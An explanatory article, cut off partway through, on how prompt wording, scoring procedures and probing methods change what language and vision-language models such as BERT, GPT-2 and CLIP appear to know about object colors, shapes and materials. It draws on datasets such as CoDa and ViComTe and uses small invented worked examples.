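# How prompt templates change what language and vision-language models appear to know about object properties

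## What is measured when a model is asked the color of a banana?

Language models learn from text, and vision-language models learn from text paired with images. To test what either kind has learned about everyday objects (that bananas are yellow, that sofas are mostly cloth, that a spoon is smaller than a face), researchers often write a one-sentence prompt about an object, leave out the property, and check which word the model predicts in its place. In the prompt "Most bananas are [MASK].", for example, [MASK] marks the missing word and the expected answer is "yellow".

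Such a sentence is a cloze template. It has a slot for an object and a blank for the object's property, so the same wording works for carrots, rulers and several hundred other objects. A review of the field, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), traces the method to work by Taylor in 1953. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, one of the earliest and most widely used versions for language models. LAMA turns stored facts into fill-in sentences and records how high each model ranks the correct word among all the words in a fixed vocabulary.

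For colors, researchers cut that vocabulary down to a short candidate set, usually the eleven basic color words of English: black, blue, brown, gray, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white and yellow. They then compare only the probabilities the model gives to the candidate colors, because it could otherwise complete the banana sentence correctly with "ripe" or "imported". Random guessing among eleven colors is right about 9 percent of the time. The usual test is also zero-shot, which means that the model gets no training for the task and no solved examples before the question.

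Three families of models come up throughout this literature. A decoder, such as GPT-2, learns to predict each word from the words before it, so researchers put each color word into the sentence in turn and compare the probabilities. A masked model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, which is the same task as filling the blank in a cloze template. CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, trained together so that matching captions and images get similar vectors (lists of numbers that represent the input). It does not predict words, so researchers give it a caption-style template such as "A photo of a banana." and train a small classifier to predict the color from the resulting vector.

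### Where the right answers come from

A color test needs correct answers to compare a model's answers against, but a banana's color varies from green when unripe to brown when old. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) therefore collected a distribution of colors for each object. Their dataset, CoDa, starts from the object labels of Open Images, a large collection of annotated photographs. They dropped labels that appear fewer than 25 times in Wikipedia, then removed by hand the words for people, broad categories such as "food", transparent things such as windows, and names longer than two words, which left 521 objects.

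Crowdworkers in the United States saw the name of each object and rated, from 1 to 5, how often it comes in each of the eleven colors. Paik and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings to add up to one, then averaged them across people to get the gold distribution, against which they score a model. Every batch of 25 objects included "spinach" as a check, and they discarded any batch in which green did not make up more than half of the spinach rating. They acknowledge that the ratings reflect what people see in the United States, since carrots, for example, come in more colors in parts of Asia.

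Some distributions are concentrated on one color, while others are spread over several. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a carrot, whose distribution is 79.7 percent orange. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CoDa* lists a ruler as 30.8 percent brown and 30.1 percent yellow, with the rest spread thinly over the other nine colors. Paik and colleagues grouped the objects by the shape of their distributions, using a clustering algorithm that ignores which colors are involved. This produced 198 single-color objects (carrot, spinach, lemon), 208 multi-color objects (apple, wine) and 115 any-color objects (shirt, car).

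Asking people is slow, and CoDa covers only color. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, built a broader dataset, ViComTe, largely from existing labels. They used Visual Genome, a set of photographs in which annotators have named and described the objects. They counted how often each noun appeared with each color, shape or material word, grouping "maroon" under red and "forest green" under green, and used the proportions as the gold distribution. For visual co-occurrence, they counted which things appear in the same scene. Absolute sizes are hard to obtain, so they sorted nouns by hand into five classes, from tiny (a pill) to huge (a mountain), and paired nouns from different classes to ask, for example, whether a book is smaller than an elephant.

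ViComTe uses CoDa's three groups but replaces the clustering with fixed thresholds. An object is single-color if one color makes up more than 80 percent of its distribution, and multi-color if no color does but four colors together make up more than 90 percent. By CoDa's figures, the lemon (73 percent yellow) and the carrot would both fall below the single-color threshold. Results for "single-color objects" in the two datasets therefore cover somewhat different kinds of objects.

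*Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language* (Norlund, Hagström and Johansson, 2021) uses a single "memory color" for each object instead of a distribution of colors. A memory color is the color people agree an object typically has. People remember bananas as yellow, for example, even though some are green or brown. Eleven annotators answered 121 color questions, and the 109 objects on which at least eight of them agreed became the Memory Colors dataset. All eleven agreed on 60 of these. Individual annotators matched the majority answer 93.7 percent of the time on average, so even a person should not be expected to get a perfect score. Because 25 of the 109 objects are white, a model that always answered "white" would score 22.9 percent.

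Visual Property Norms covers the widest range of properties. Hagström and Johansson (2022), in *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?*, derived it from an existing psychological study in which 30 people per object wrote down the features that came to mind. For example, 29 people wrote that a fern is green, and 17 wrote that a cherry has a stalk. Hagström and Johansson kept the visual features that are a single item in BERT's vocabulary and follow "is", "has", "has a" or "made of". This gave 6,541 features mentioned by at least two people, but only 613 mentioned by at least twenty. The number of people who mention a feature measures how readily it comes to mind, which is related to how common the feature is but not the same.

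| Dataset | Properties | Size | Source of gold answers | Candidate answers | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDa | Color | 521 objects | Crowdworkers' ratings | 11 | 10 cloze, 10 caption-style |
| ViComTe | Color; shape; material; size; co-occurrence | 2,877; 706; 1,423; 4,000; 2,108 pairs | Visual Genome labels; hand-sorted sizes | 12; 12; 18; 107; 5,939 | 7; 7; 7; 8; 4 |
| Memory Colors | Color | 109 objects | Majority of 11 annotators | 11 | 13 |
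| Visual Property Norms | Visible qualities, parts and materials | 6,541 features | Features listed by 30 people per object | 614 | 8 |

### How to score an answer

Researchers compare the model's distribution over the candidate set with the gold distribution to see how close the two are. The simplest measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of objects for which the model's most probable color is also the most common color in the gold distribution.

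Spearman's rho (ρ) compares the whole ranking. The researcher ranks the n colors in both distributions, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each color, and, if there are no ties, computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Kendall's tau (τ) uses the same scale but compares pairs of colors. It is the number of pairs that both distributions put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

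Jensen-Shannon divergence looks at the shares themselves instead of the ranks. For a gold distribution P and a model's distribution Q, let M be their average. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the colors. It is 0 when the two distributions coincide and 1 when they have no color in common, so here a low number is good.

A small invented case shows how far these measures can disagree. Suppose the candidate set has four colors, and two models are asked about bananas:

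| Color | Gold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Green | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Brown | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Red | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Model A ranks green above yellow but has everything else in order. Green and yellow are each off by one rank, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, but its top answer is wrong, so its top-1 accuracy is 0. Model B ranks yellow first, so its top-1 accuracy is 1, but it puts red second and green last. Those two colors are each off by two ranks, so Σd² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. Kendall's tau is also higher for A, at 0.67 compared with 0 for B. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is nearly the same for both, at 0.07 for A and 0.08 for B.

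The gap between the measures widens with eleven colors. A model that swaps yellow and green but ranks the other nine colors perfectly still reaches a ρ of 0.99, because the formula penalizes a swap at the top no more than a swap between pink and purple at the bottom. Much of ρ therefore depends on the order of colors that bananas hardly ever have. Top-1 accuracy depends only on the top-ranked color, so for the ruler it counts brown as right and yellow as wrong, even though their ratings differ by less than one percentage point.

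Paik and colleagues, who report all four measures, warn that top-1 accuracy favors objects with few colors, so it can't be used to compare their groups of objects directly. Zhang and colleagues use ρ and top-1 accuracy. They chose ρ over Pearson correlation because they cared more about the order of the colors than their exact shares. Both teams average ρ over objects and multiply it by 100, so a reported 41.7 means 0.417. In Visual Property Norms, an object such as a cherry has several correct features, so Hagström and Johansson use mean average precision, which is high when the correct answers are near the top of the model's ranking.

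### Reporting bias

These measures can also compare two sources of data without a model. Zhang and colleagues compared their Visual Genome colors with CoDa's human ratings and found an average ρ of 64.3 over 355 shared objects. For colors they mined from Wikipedia sentences, the average was only 33.4, over 302 objects. Some of the disagreement is accidental. Mice are black in Visual Genome because most of them are computer mice, and penguins are blue in the Wikipedia data because there is an article on a species called the blue penguin. But a good part of the gap has a systematic cause, and the banana is the standard example.

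Paik and colleagues found that the phrase "green banana" is 332 percent more frequent than "yellow banana" in the Google Books collection. Writers take the yellow for granted and mention a banana's color when it is unusual or when it matters. Paik and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, by which speakers give as much information as the occasion requires and no more. As a result, text misrepresents how common a property is, which is usually called reporting bias. The bias is not limited to color. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) cites the observation that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe".

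The banana may be unrepresentative, but Paik and colleagues counted all 521 objects. In Google Books, a color word comes directly before the name of a single-color object in 5.6 percent of the name's appearances, compared with 9.7 percent for multi-color objects and 20.3 percent for any-color objects. We would expect this pattern if writers name colors mainly when readers could not guess them.

It is less clear that the colors books do name are more misleading for single-color objects. The average ρ between book counts and human ratings is 41.7 for that group, against 47.1 and 43.5 for the other two, but objects within each group differ far more than that (standard deviations are between 26 and 31). Paik and colleagues also call the counting method an approximation, since it catches "yellow banana" but not "the bananas had turned yellow".

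Reporting bias makes a model's wrong answers hard to interpret. A model that learned the statistics of its training text perfectly might well answer "green" because the text itself is misleading. When Liu and colleagues gave RoBERTa the sentence "It is commonly known that most bananas have the color", followed by a blank, it ranked "green" first. They also found that much larger text-only models partly avoid the problem, so it is not a fixed limit on learning from text.

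Image captions have their own reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues show that caption writers rarely count objects or say which one is to the left of another. They expect less trouble with color, because color words are frequent in captions ("black" alone appears in 3.2 percent of those in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images) and because black looks much the same on shoes as on a horse. A model can combine "yellow" with "banana" even if captions rarely pair them.

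### What "knows" could mean

Whether a model that ranks "yellow" first knows that bananas are yellow depends on how we define knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that the literature on language models has no well-defined notion of it. At least three definitions are in use.

By the most generous standard, a model knows the color if it gives the right answer once. LAMA uses a similar standard, testing each fact with one sentence on the assumption that a model that ranks the true words high has more factual knowledge. A correct answer must have some source, but with eleven candidates, that source can be luck or a tendency to answer "white" to everything.

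Crediting a model with knowledge if it succeeds under any one wording makes more sense when the aim is to establish what the model doesn't know. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (November 2026) applied this rule to small language models that direct agents among household objects. The test put 111 object names into five wordings, including cloze completion, and counted a name as a real gap in knowledge only if the model failed under all five. The overall score, however, was the average over the five wordings.

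A stricter reading requires the right answer under every fair wording. Gekhman and colleagues give this a precise form. For one wording of a question, they take every pair made of a correct and an incorrect answer and compute the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They then average over all paraphrases of the question, and speak of perfect knowledge only if the average is exactly 1. For the banana, "yellow" would have to beat each of the ten other colors in every phrasing. (In their own experiment they used a single phrasing per question, because the computation was already expensive.)

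*KScope* (2025) makes similar but finer distinctions, classifying a model's state on each question by whether its answers are consistent and whether they include the correct one. A model that sometimes answers yellow and sometimes green has "conflicting correct knowledge", while one that always answers green has "consistent wrong knowledge".

The strict reading is hard to apply because it is unclear which wordings are "fair". One of CoDa's templates, "This banana is [MASK].", is about a single banana, which could be green. One of ViComTe's has the form "[object] can be of color [color]", and bananas can be green too. A model that changes its answer between these and "Most bananas are [MASK]." may be answering three different questions correctly. Researchers therefore have to decide which wordings ask for the typical color before they can require agreement across them.

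Both readings so far judge a model by its output. A model could also be said to know the color if the information is present inside it, whether or not any prompt brings it out. Researchers test for this with a trained probe, a small classifier fitted to the model's internal vectors while the model is left unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues compared a probe with the best scores they could get from output probabilities, using factual questions such as who wrote a book. The probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in all three models they tried. In 9 percent of the questions, it scored the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

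In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) used probes on vision encoders. They turned photographs gray, evened out the brightness, and found that a linear classifier could still predict an object's typical color from the encoders' vectors. Its accuracy was well above the 14 percent expected from always guessing the most common color. Since the visible color was gone, the classifier had to rely on other information about the object, such as what kind of thing it is.

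Probe results are also open to doubt, because a probe learns from labels that the researchers supply. If its training included "banana, yellow", it may get bananas right without using any information from the model about their color. Chen and colleagues, like Paik and colleagues before them, therefore test a probe only on objects absent from its training. Even then, Chen and colleagues stress, a probe shows that information is accessible, not that the model uses it when it answers.

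The researchers who built these tests are careful about the word "knowledge". Paik and colleagues decline to say exactly what language models do and do not capture. Hagström and Johansson found that scores varied so much with the phrasing of the query that they were unsure what a cloze task measures, and whether it makes sense to say that language models have knowledge at all.

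## How does a template become an answer in a decoder, a masked model and CLIP?

Decoders and masked models output probabilities for words, and CLIP outputs a vector, so researchers need a different procedure for each to rank the eleven colors. The choice of procedure can change the answer the same model gives.

Paik and colleagues gave CoDa two groups of templates because ordinary text and image captions are worded differently. The cloze group has plural sentences such as "Most apples are [MASK]." and singular ones such as "This apple is [MASK]." For the caption-style group, they took most of the templates that CLIP's developers used with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They left out any that describe an object in an unnatural state, such as "a photo of a dirty banana".

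Their standard example is an apple. Decoders and masked models get "Most apples are ...", with the color missing. CLIP gets "A photo of an apple.", which has no blank and does not mention color.

### Masked models: reading the blank

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 30,000 of them for BERT). The researcher puts the [MASK] token where the color belongs and runs the model once. At that position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on all the other tokens in the sentence. Paik and colleagues keep the probabilities of the eleven color words, drop the rest, and rescale what is left so that it adds up to one:

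Q(c) = P(c | template) / Σ P(c′ | template),

where c is one color and the sum runs over all eleven. Q is the distribution that they compare with the gold distribution.

Suppose, as an invented example with only four candidate colors, that a model fills the blank in "Most apples are [MASK]." with these probabilities: red 0.030, green 0.045, yellow 0.012 and brown 0.003. The other 0.91 goes to words such as "edible" and "imported". The four colors add up to 0.09, so after rescaling, green has 50 percent, red 33, yellow 13 and brown 3, which makes green the model's answer.

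Dropping the 0.91 hides how much probability the model gave the four colors. Another model that gave them only 0.0009 in total, in the same proportions, would get the same score, even though its ranking would depend on differences between tiny probabilities.

### Decoders: finishing the sentence

A decoder has no token that stands for a missing word in the middle of a sentence. The researcher therefore writes out eleven sentences, "Most apples are red.", "Most apples are green." and so on, and computes the probability of each. The formula is the chain rule, which Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, write as

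log P(W) = Σ log P(w_t | w_1, ..., w_(t−1)),

where W is the sentence and w_t is its t-th token. Paik and colleagues take the color whose sentence has the highest probability. Dividing each sentence's probability by the sum over all eleven gives a distribution like the one from a masked model.

For "Most apples are red." the formula adds up five terms, one for each word and one for the period. The first three are the same for every color, so they cancel out in the comparison. What remains is the probability of the color after "Most apples are" and the probability of a period after the color. With invented numbers again:

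| Color | Color after "Most apples are" | Period after the color | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.0060 | 49% |
| Green | 0.024 | 0.20 | 0.0048 | 39% |
| Yellow | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.0012 | 10% |
| Brown | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 2% |

Green is the most probable next word, but the complete sentence is more probable with red. This could happen if the decoder often continued the green sentence with a phrase like "when they are young", leaving less probability for a period.

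Words after the blank matter much more when they include the object. *Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) tested colors with ten templates. Five of them put the color before the object, as in "A photo of a [\*] apple", where [\*] marks the blank. A masked model uses "apple" directly when it fills the blank, but a decoder can't, so its probability for "red" after "A photo of a" is the same whether the sentence will end in "apple", "banana" or "car".

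The object affects the score one word later, through the probability of "apple" after "A photo of a red". Suppose a decoder gives "black" a probability of 0.006 and "red" 0.002 after "A photo of a", and gives "apple" a probability of 0.0001 after "black" and 0.003 after "red". The red sentence is then ten times as probable as the black one, although "black" was three times as probable as "red" as the next word. A researcher who compared only the color probabilities would record "black" for every object in the dataset, because the words before the color are always the same.

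In principle, finishing the sentence loses no information. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(left, c, right) / Σ P(left, c′, right) = P(c | left, right, one of the eleven colors),

where "left" and "right" are the words on either side of the slot. The rescaled sentence probabilities are therefore the decoder's own probabilities for each color given the words on both sides, which is also what a masked model estimates at its blank. The difference is in how the two arrive at it. The decoder's figure depends on how well it predicts "apple" from "red", and any error there carries over into the color ranking.

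### When a property takes more than one token

Common color words are usually single tokens, but rarer words are not. For example, BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". A decoder can easily score a word like this, because the chain rule adds one term per piece. Scoring it is harder with a masked model, because one [MASK] can hold only one token.

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving such words out. Hagström and Johansson did this in Visual Property Norms. Alper and colleagues report that "purple" takes several tokens, so they dropped the purple items from a set of 20 fruits and vegetables, which left 15.

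Zhang and colleagues kept the longer words in ViComTe but scored only their first token. This takes little compute and works for large candidate sets, such as the one for visual co-occurrence. However, many words can share a first token. If a tokenizer split "semicircle", one of ViComTe's shapes, into "semi" and "circle", the score would also include the probability of "semifinal". Two candidates with the same first token would get the same score.

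Pseudo-log-likelihood is a more thorough method. Salazar and colleagues used it to choose between alternative transcriptions and translations, but it works for any set of complete sentences. The researcher writes the color into the sentence, hides one token at a time, and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens:

PLL(W) = Σ log P(w_t | all the other tokens of W).

For "Most apples are red.", that takes five runs of the model, or 55 for eleven colors, while reading the blank takes only one. The result also can't be compared directly with a decoder's log probability. It counts the link between apples and red twice, once when the model predicts "red" from "apples" and again when it predicts "apples" from "red", while the chain rule used for a decoder counts it only once.

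*A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) shows that words split into several tokens cause problems here too. When the model predicts "so" in "souvenir", "so" is easy to guess because the model can already use "uven" and "ir". Each piece gets a high probability even if nobody would expect a souvenir in that sentence, so the original method scores rare words too highly.

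Kauf and Ivanova compared two corrections. Their left-to-right version hides the target token together with the later tokens of the same word, while their whole-word version hides all the tokens of the word at once. An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a tokenizer splits "maroon" into "mar" and "oon", and count only the terms for the color word in "Most apples are maroon.":

| Method | "mar" | "oon" | "maroon" | "red", for comparison |
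|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | 0.002 | not used | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Original pseudo-log-likelihood | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Left-to-right | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Whole word | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.02 |

The original method makes maroon fifteen times as probable as red, while the left-to-right method makes red twenty times as probable as maroon. The whole-word method favors red by a much larger ratio, because the model has to predict "oon" without seeing "mar".

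Kauf and Ivanova tested all three methods on 782 pairs of short sentences, in which BERT had to split about a fifth of the words into multiple tokens. Under the original method, sentences with more tokens tended to get better scores, the opposite of what one would expect. Both corrections fixed this, and the left-to-right version agreed best with word frequency and with GPT-2's sentence probabilities. On BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs that test grammar, the left-to-right version raised four models' scores by 0.2 to 1.3 points over the original method.

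The correction should matter little for tests of the eleven basic colors, but more for materials, shapes and co-occurring objects, where long words are more common. It doesn't stop synonyms from splitting probability between them (Kauf and Ivanova mention "computer" and "laptop"). In a test of properties, "gray" and "grey" or "wood" and "wooden" would also split probability, so a candidate set with only one form of each undercounts the property.

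*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that a single mask could make a split word look less probable than it is, but uses a similar remedy, masking a fixed number of the following tokens as well. It tries both one mask and six, and keeps whichever scores better on each task. Kauf and Ivanova's measurements suggest that overrating split words is the main problem, at least in BERT. Keeping the better of two scores also favors the model, as keeping the better of two templates would.

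### CLIP: from a vector to a color

BERT and GPT-2 have a final layer, often called a word-prediction head, that turns their internal vectors into probabilities for words. CLIP has no such layer. Its text encoder turns "A photo of an apple." into a list of numbers, and the researcher needs another way to get the color from those numbers.

The usual means is a trained probe. The one that Paik and colleagues use is a small neural network with two layers, which turns CLIP's vectors into color distributions. For each vector v, the network computes one score z per color, and the shares follow from

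Q(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_c′).

If our apple had invented scores of 2.0 for red, 1.2 for green, 0.1 for yellow and −1.0 for brown, the shares would be 61 percent red, 27 percent green, 9 percent yellow and 3 percent brown. The probe learns from up to 311 of CoDa's objects.

Part of a probe's success can come from its labels, so Paik and colleagues also trained the probe on ten subsets of the objects, from a single object to all 311, and recorded how quickly its predictions improved. The easier it is to extract color from a model's vectors, the fewer examples the probe should need. They also fitted probes to copies of RoBERTa and CLIP with random weights, which gives an idea of what a probe can learn without the model's training.

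Zhang and colleagues used a simpler probe, logistic regression, in which each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. They trained it on 80 percent of the objects in ViComTe and tested it on the rest. Each training example pairs an object with only its most common property, so an apple would be labeled red. The probability the probe gives to green is therefore an estimate of how likely green is to be the most common color of apples, not of how many apples are green. Yet Zhang and colleagues compare the probe's whole ranking with the gold distribution, including the colors that never appeared as that object's label.

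Alper and colleagues designed Stroop probing to probe CLIP without labels. They named it after the Stroop effect in psychology, in which people take longer to name the color of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue. They expected a word that doesn't fit its sentence to change the sentence's vector more than a word that does.

For an apple, the procedure starts with "A photo of a [\*] apple". CLIP has no mask token, so the researchers put a fixed token in the slot and encode the sentence as a vector v₀. They then encode "A photo of a red apple" and the same sentence with each of the other colors, which gives a vector v_c for each color c. The score is the cosine similarity,

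s(c) = (v₀ · v_c) / (|v₀| |v_c|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The color with the highest score is the answer. If red scored 0.95, green 0.93, yellow 0.90 and brown 0.88, the answer would be red.

A color might score high for other reasons, though. A word that has little effect on any sentence would score high for apples, bananas and cars alike. The token chosen for the slot also affects v₀, so it could affect the ranking.

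Stroop probing also works much worse for some models than for others. Alper and colleagues tested models on 52 words with typical colors and on the 15 fruits and vegetables, with nine candidate colors, so guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time. When they read BERT's answers from the blank, it was right for 35 percent of the words and 40 percent of the fruits and vegetables. With Stroop probing, it was right for 14 and 7 percent. RoBERTa fell from 43 to 18 percent on the words and from 33 to 20 percent on the fruits and vegetables.

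BERT reveals more information about color when it fills in a blank than under Stroop probing, so its low Stroop score doesn't mean that it lacks this information. A low Stroop score for CLIP would be hard to interpret for the same reason. Alper and colleagues use the blank for models that have a word-prediction head and Stroop probing for those that don't. Each model gets the better of the methods available to it, but differences between BERT's and CLIP's results may partly reflect the difference in method.

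CLIP can also do what its developers trained it to do, which is to match captions to images. The researcher encodes an image x and one caption for each color, such as "A photo of a red apple", as a vector t_c, and computes

Q(c | x) = exp(k · cos(x, t_c)) / Σ exp(k · cos(x, t_c′)),

where k is a scaling factor that the model learns in training. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tests how CLIP associates color labels with very simple images, each of which shows one colored shape on a plain background. There are eight shapes and eleven colors, with 500 images of each combination in different positions, sizes and rotations.

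However, a model can match a photograph of a red apple with the word "red" because the color is in the picture, even if it has learned nothing about apples in general. To test whether a model has learned an object's typical color, researchers would need to remove the color from the images, as in the gray photographs that Chen and colleagues used with their probes.

### Vision-language models without an image

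Oscar, VisualBERT and LXMERT can predict words, so researchers can treat the word a model predicts for a blank as its answer, as with BERT. But these models learned to fill blanks in captions and questions with the image as part of the input. To test what they have learned about apples in general, researchers have to remove the image.

How researchers run a vision-language model on text alone depends on the model. VisualBERT puts vectors for 36 image regions in the same sequence as the word vectors, so researchers can leave out the image vectors. LXMERT processes text and image separately, then combines them in layers that pass information between the two. Hagström and Johansson removed the visual part so that only the text reaches these layers. Zhang and colleagues added a word-prediction head to Oscar, which has the same basic design as BERT, and gave it only text.

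In their work on Visual Property Norms, Hagström and Johansson could not rule out that the missing image lowered the scores. Hagström and Johansson (2022), in *How to Adapt Pre-trained Vision-and-Language Models to a Text-only Input?*, then compared seven ways of dealing with it:

- leave the image out;
- leave it out after a little extra training on text alone;
- fill the gap with the average of many images;
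- use a black image;
- use zeros;
- use artificial image vectors, tuned so that the model predicts text well;
- let CLIP produce a stand-in for the image from the sentence itself, which was possible only for CLIP-BERT, a version of BERT with further training on CLIP's image vectors.

The choice of method for handling the missing image changed a model's average score by at most 0.02 on GLUE, a set of general language tasks that the models are trained on. It made a significant difference on Visual Property Norms, which they are not trained on, and no method was best for all the models. LXMERT did best with the image left out, VisualBERT after extra training on text, and CLIP-BERT with tuned image vectors. Hagström and Johansson suggest that training on the GLUE tasks gives a model the chance to adapt to the missing image.

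The image may be only part of the explanation. All three winning combinations involved some training on the text of LXMERT's dataset, which consists of captions and questions about images. Hagström and Johansson point out that this text resembles the test sentences more closely, so the models may have benefited from familiar wording. They also tried FLAVA, whose text encoder is designed to work without an image, and it scored lower than all three adapted models. But FLAVA had different training data, so the comparison is inconclusive.

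Zhang and colleagues tried another way to make up for the missing image, training a copy of BERT on the text of image captions and questions to reproduce Oscar's word predictions. With answers averaged over all templates, this copy named the top color correctly for 27.5 percent of objects, compared with 24.0 percent for Oscar. But it did worse than Oscar on shape (37.3 versus 53.0 percent) and material (37.7 versus 43.3 percent). If the missing image had lowered Oscar's accuracy on all three properties, we would expect the copy to do better on all three.

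It is therefore unclear how much worse these models perform without an image. When one fails to output "red" as the color of apples, it may not have learned the color, or text without an image may be unlike its training data.

### Comparing scores across procedures

Here are the invented results for the apple side by side:

| Color | Masked model, share | Decoder, share | CLIP with trained probe, share | CLIP with Stroop probing, cosine |
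|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Green | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Yellow | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Brown | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

Top-1 accuracy and rank correlations work for every column because they need only the order of the colors. Jensen-Shannon divergence needs shares, so we would have to convert the cosines to shares. The formula for matching captions to images could do this, but CLIP learned its scaling factor k for comparing a sentence with an image, not with another sentence. The divergence from the gold distribution would therefore depend mostly on our choice of k. With k = 1, each of the four colors would get between 24 and 26 percent, but with k = 100, red would get 87 percent.

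The bigger difficulty is that a trained probe learns from labeled examples, which a zero-shot test doesn't use. The template "A photo of an apple." doesn't mention color, so only the labels make this a test of color. The probe also learns from them which colors are common overall and how concentrated the distributions tend to be. In a zero-shot test, the template has to provide all of this information, and it also biases the model toward certain answers.

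Paik and colleagues found that probes trained on only 14 objects came closer to the gold distributions, by Jensen-Shannon divergence, than the zero-shot answers had. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, BERT's top color was right for 11.7 percent of objects when they averaged its zero-shot answers over the templates, and for 51.4 percent when they trained a classifier on its vectors. For shape, accuracy rose from 6.7 to 78.4 percent.

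Part of that difference comes from template selection rather than training on labels, because the classifier's result is for the template with the best test accuracy. Counting BERT as correct whenever any of the seven templates produces the right color raises its zero-shot accuracy to 41.8 percent. The remaining gap of about ten points is a better estimate of what the training added, but still a rough one, because the rules for choosing templates differ.

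Both teams also fitted the same kind of probe to their text-only models, which makes the comparison with CLIP fairer. But BERT and GPT-2 are then no longer tested on predicting words, the task they were trained on. Stroop probing avoids training a classifier, but the published scores still depend on labels, because Alper and colleagues report each model's best result over all the templates, and identifying the best template requires the right answers.

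## How far do scores move when only the wording changes?

Researchers first measured the effect of wording in tests of factual knowledge, such as where someone was born or which company makes a product. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* used one hand-written template for each of 41 relations, or kinds of fact, with up to 1,000 facts per relation. The template for place of birth was "[S] was born in [O]", where [S] is the person and [O] is the missing place. Averaged over the relations, BERT-base got 31.1 percent of the facts right and BERT-large got 32.3 percent.

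For some relations, the team tried other templates and found both better and worse ones. They argued that a score from a single template is therefore a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared this to a database that stores a relation as "works-For" and returns nothing when a user asks for "is-working-for", even though it contains the facts.

A template can raise a model's score without drawing out any more knowledge. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that more than half of the answers for the native language relation are "French". A model would get most of those facts right if the template led it to answer "French" for everybody. Always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0 percent overall, not far below BERT.

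Jiang and colleagues looked for better templates in two ways. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both halves of a known fact and kept the words that connect them, and they translated templates into German and back to get paraphrases. They then picked the best template for each relation, or learned a weight for each one, using facts that were not in the test. The table gives their best results, with two ways of averaging:

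| Model | Averaged over | Original template | Best single template | Weighted templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Facts | 31.1 | 34.1 | 39.6 |
| BERT-base | Distinct answers | 22.8 | 22.8 | 26.6 |
| BERT-large | Facts | 32.3 | 39.4 | 43.9 |
| BERT-large | Distinct answers | 25.7 | 28.1 | 30.7 |

BERT-base with a better template scores higher than BERT-large with the original one when every fact counts equally, although BERT-large has three times as many parameters. When every distinct answer counts equally instead, so that "French" has no more weight than "Malayalam", the best single template doesn't improve BERT-base's score, so its three-point gain on the first measure probably came from facts with common answers. Combining several weighted templates raises both scores, but raises the second less.

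The gains for single relations can be much larger. Changing "plays in [O] position" to "plays at [O] position" added 23.2 points, and changing "was created in" to "was made in" added 10.8. The biggest gain, 60 points, came from replacing "is affiliated with the [O] religion" with "who converted to [O]", which also changes the meaning, since most religious people never converted. Jiang and colleagues chose these examples because the gains were large, so the examples are not typical.

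The three models that Jiang and colleagues compared all scored higher with better templates, but their ranking stayed the same. With the original templates, ERNIE (a model with added information about named people and things) scored 32.1 percent, BERT-base 31.1 and KnowBert, a model similar to ERNIE, 26.2. With the best weighted templates, they scored 43.8, 39.6 and 34.6. ERNIE's lead over BERT-base grew from 1.0 to 4.2 points.

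### Do paraphrases get the same answer?

An average score doesn't show whether a model's answer changes when a question is reworded. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, using ParaRel, a set of 328 paraphrased templates for 38 relations. They call a model consistent if its answer stays the same across paraphrases. If a model answers "Paris" under four paraphrases and "London" under a fifth, six of the ten possible pairs of paraphrases agree, so its consistency for this fact is 60 percent. Correctness doesn't affect the calculation, so a model that always answered "London" would be perfectly consistent.

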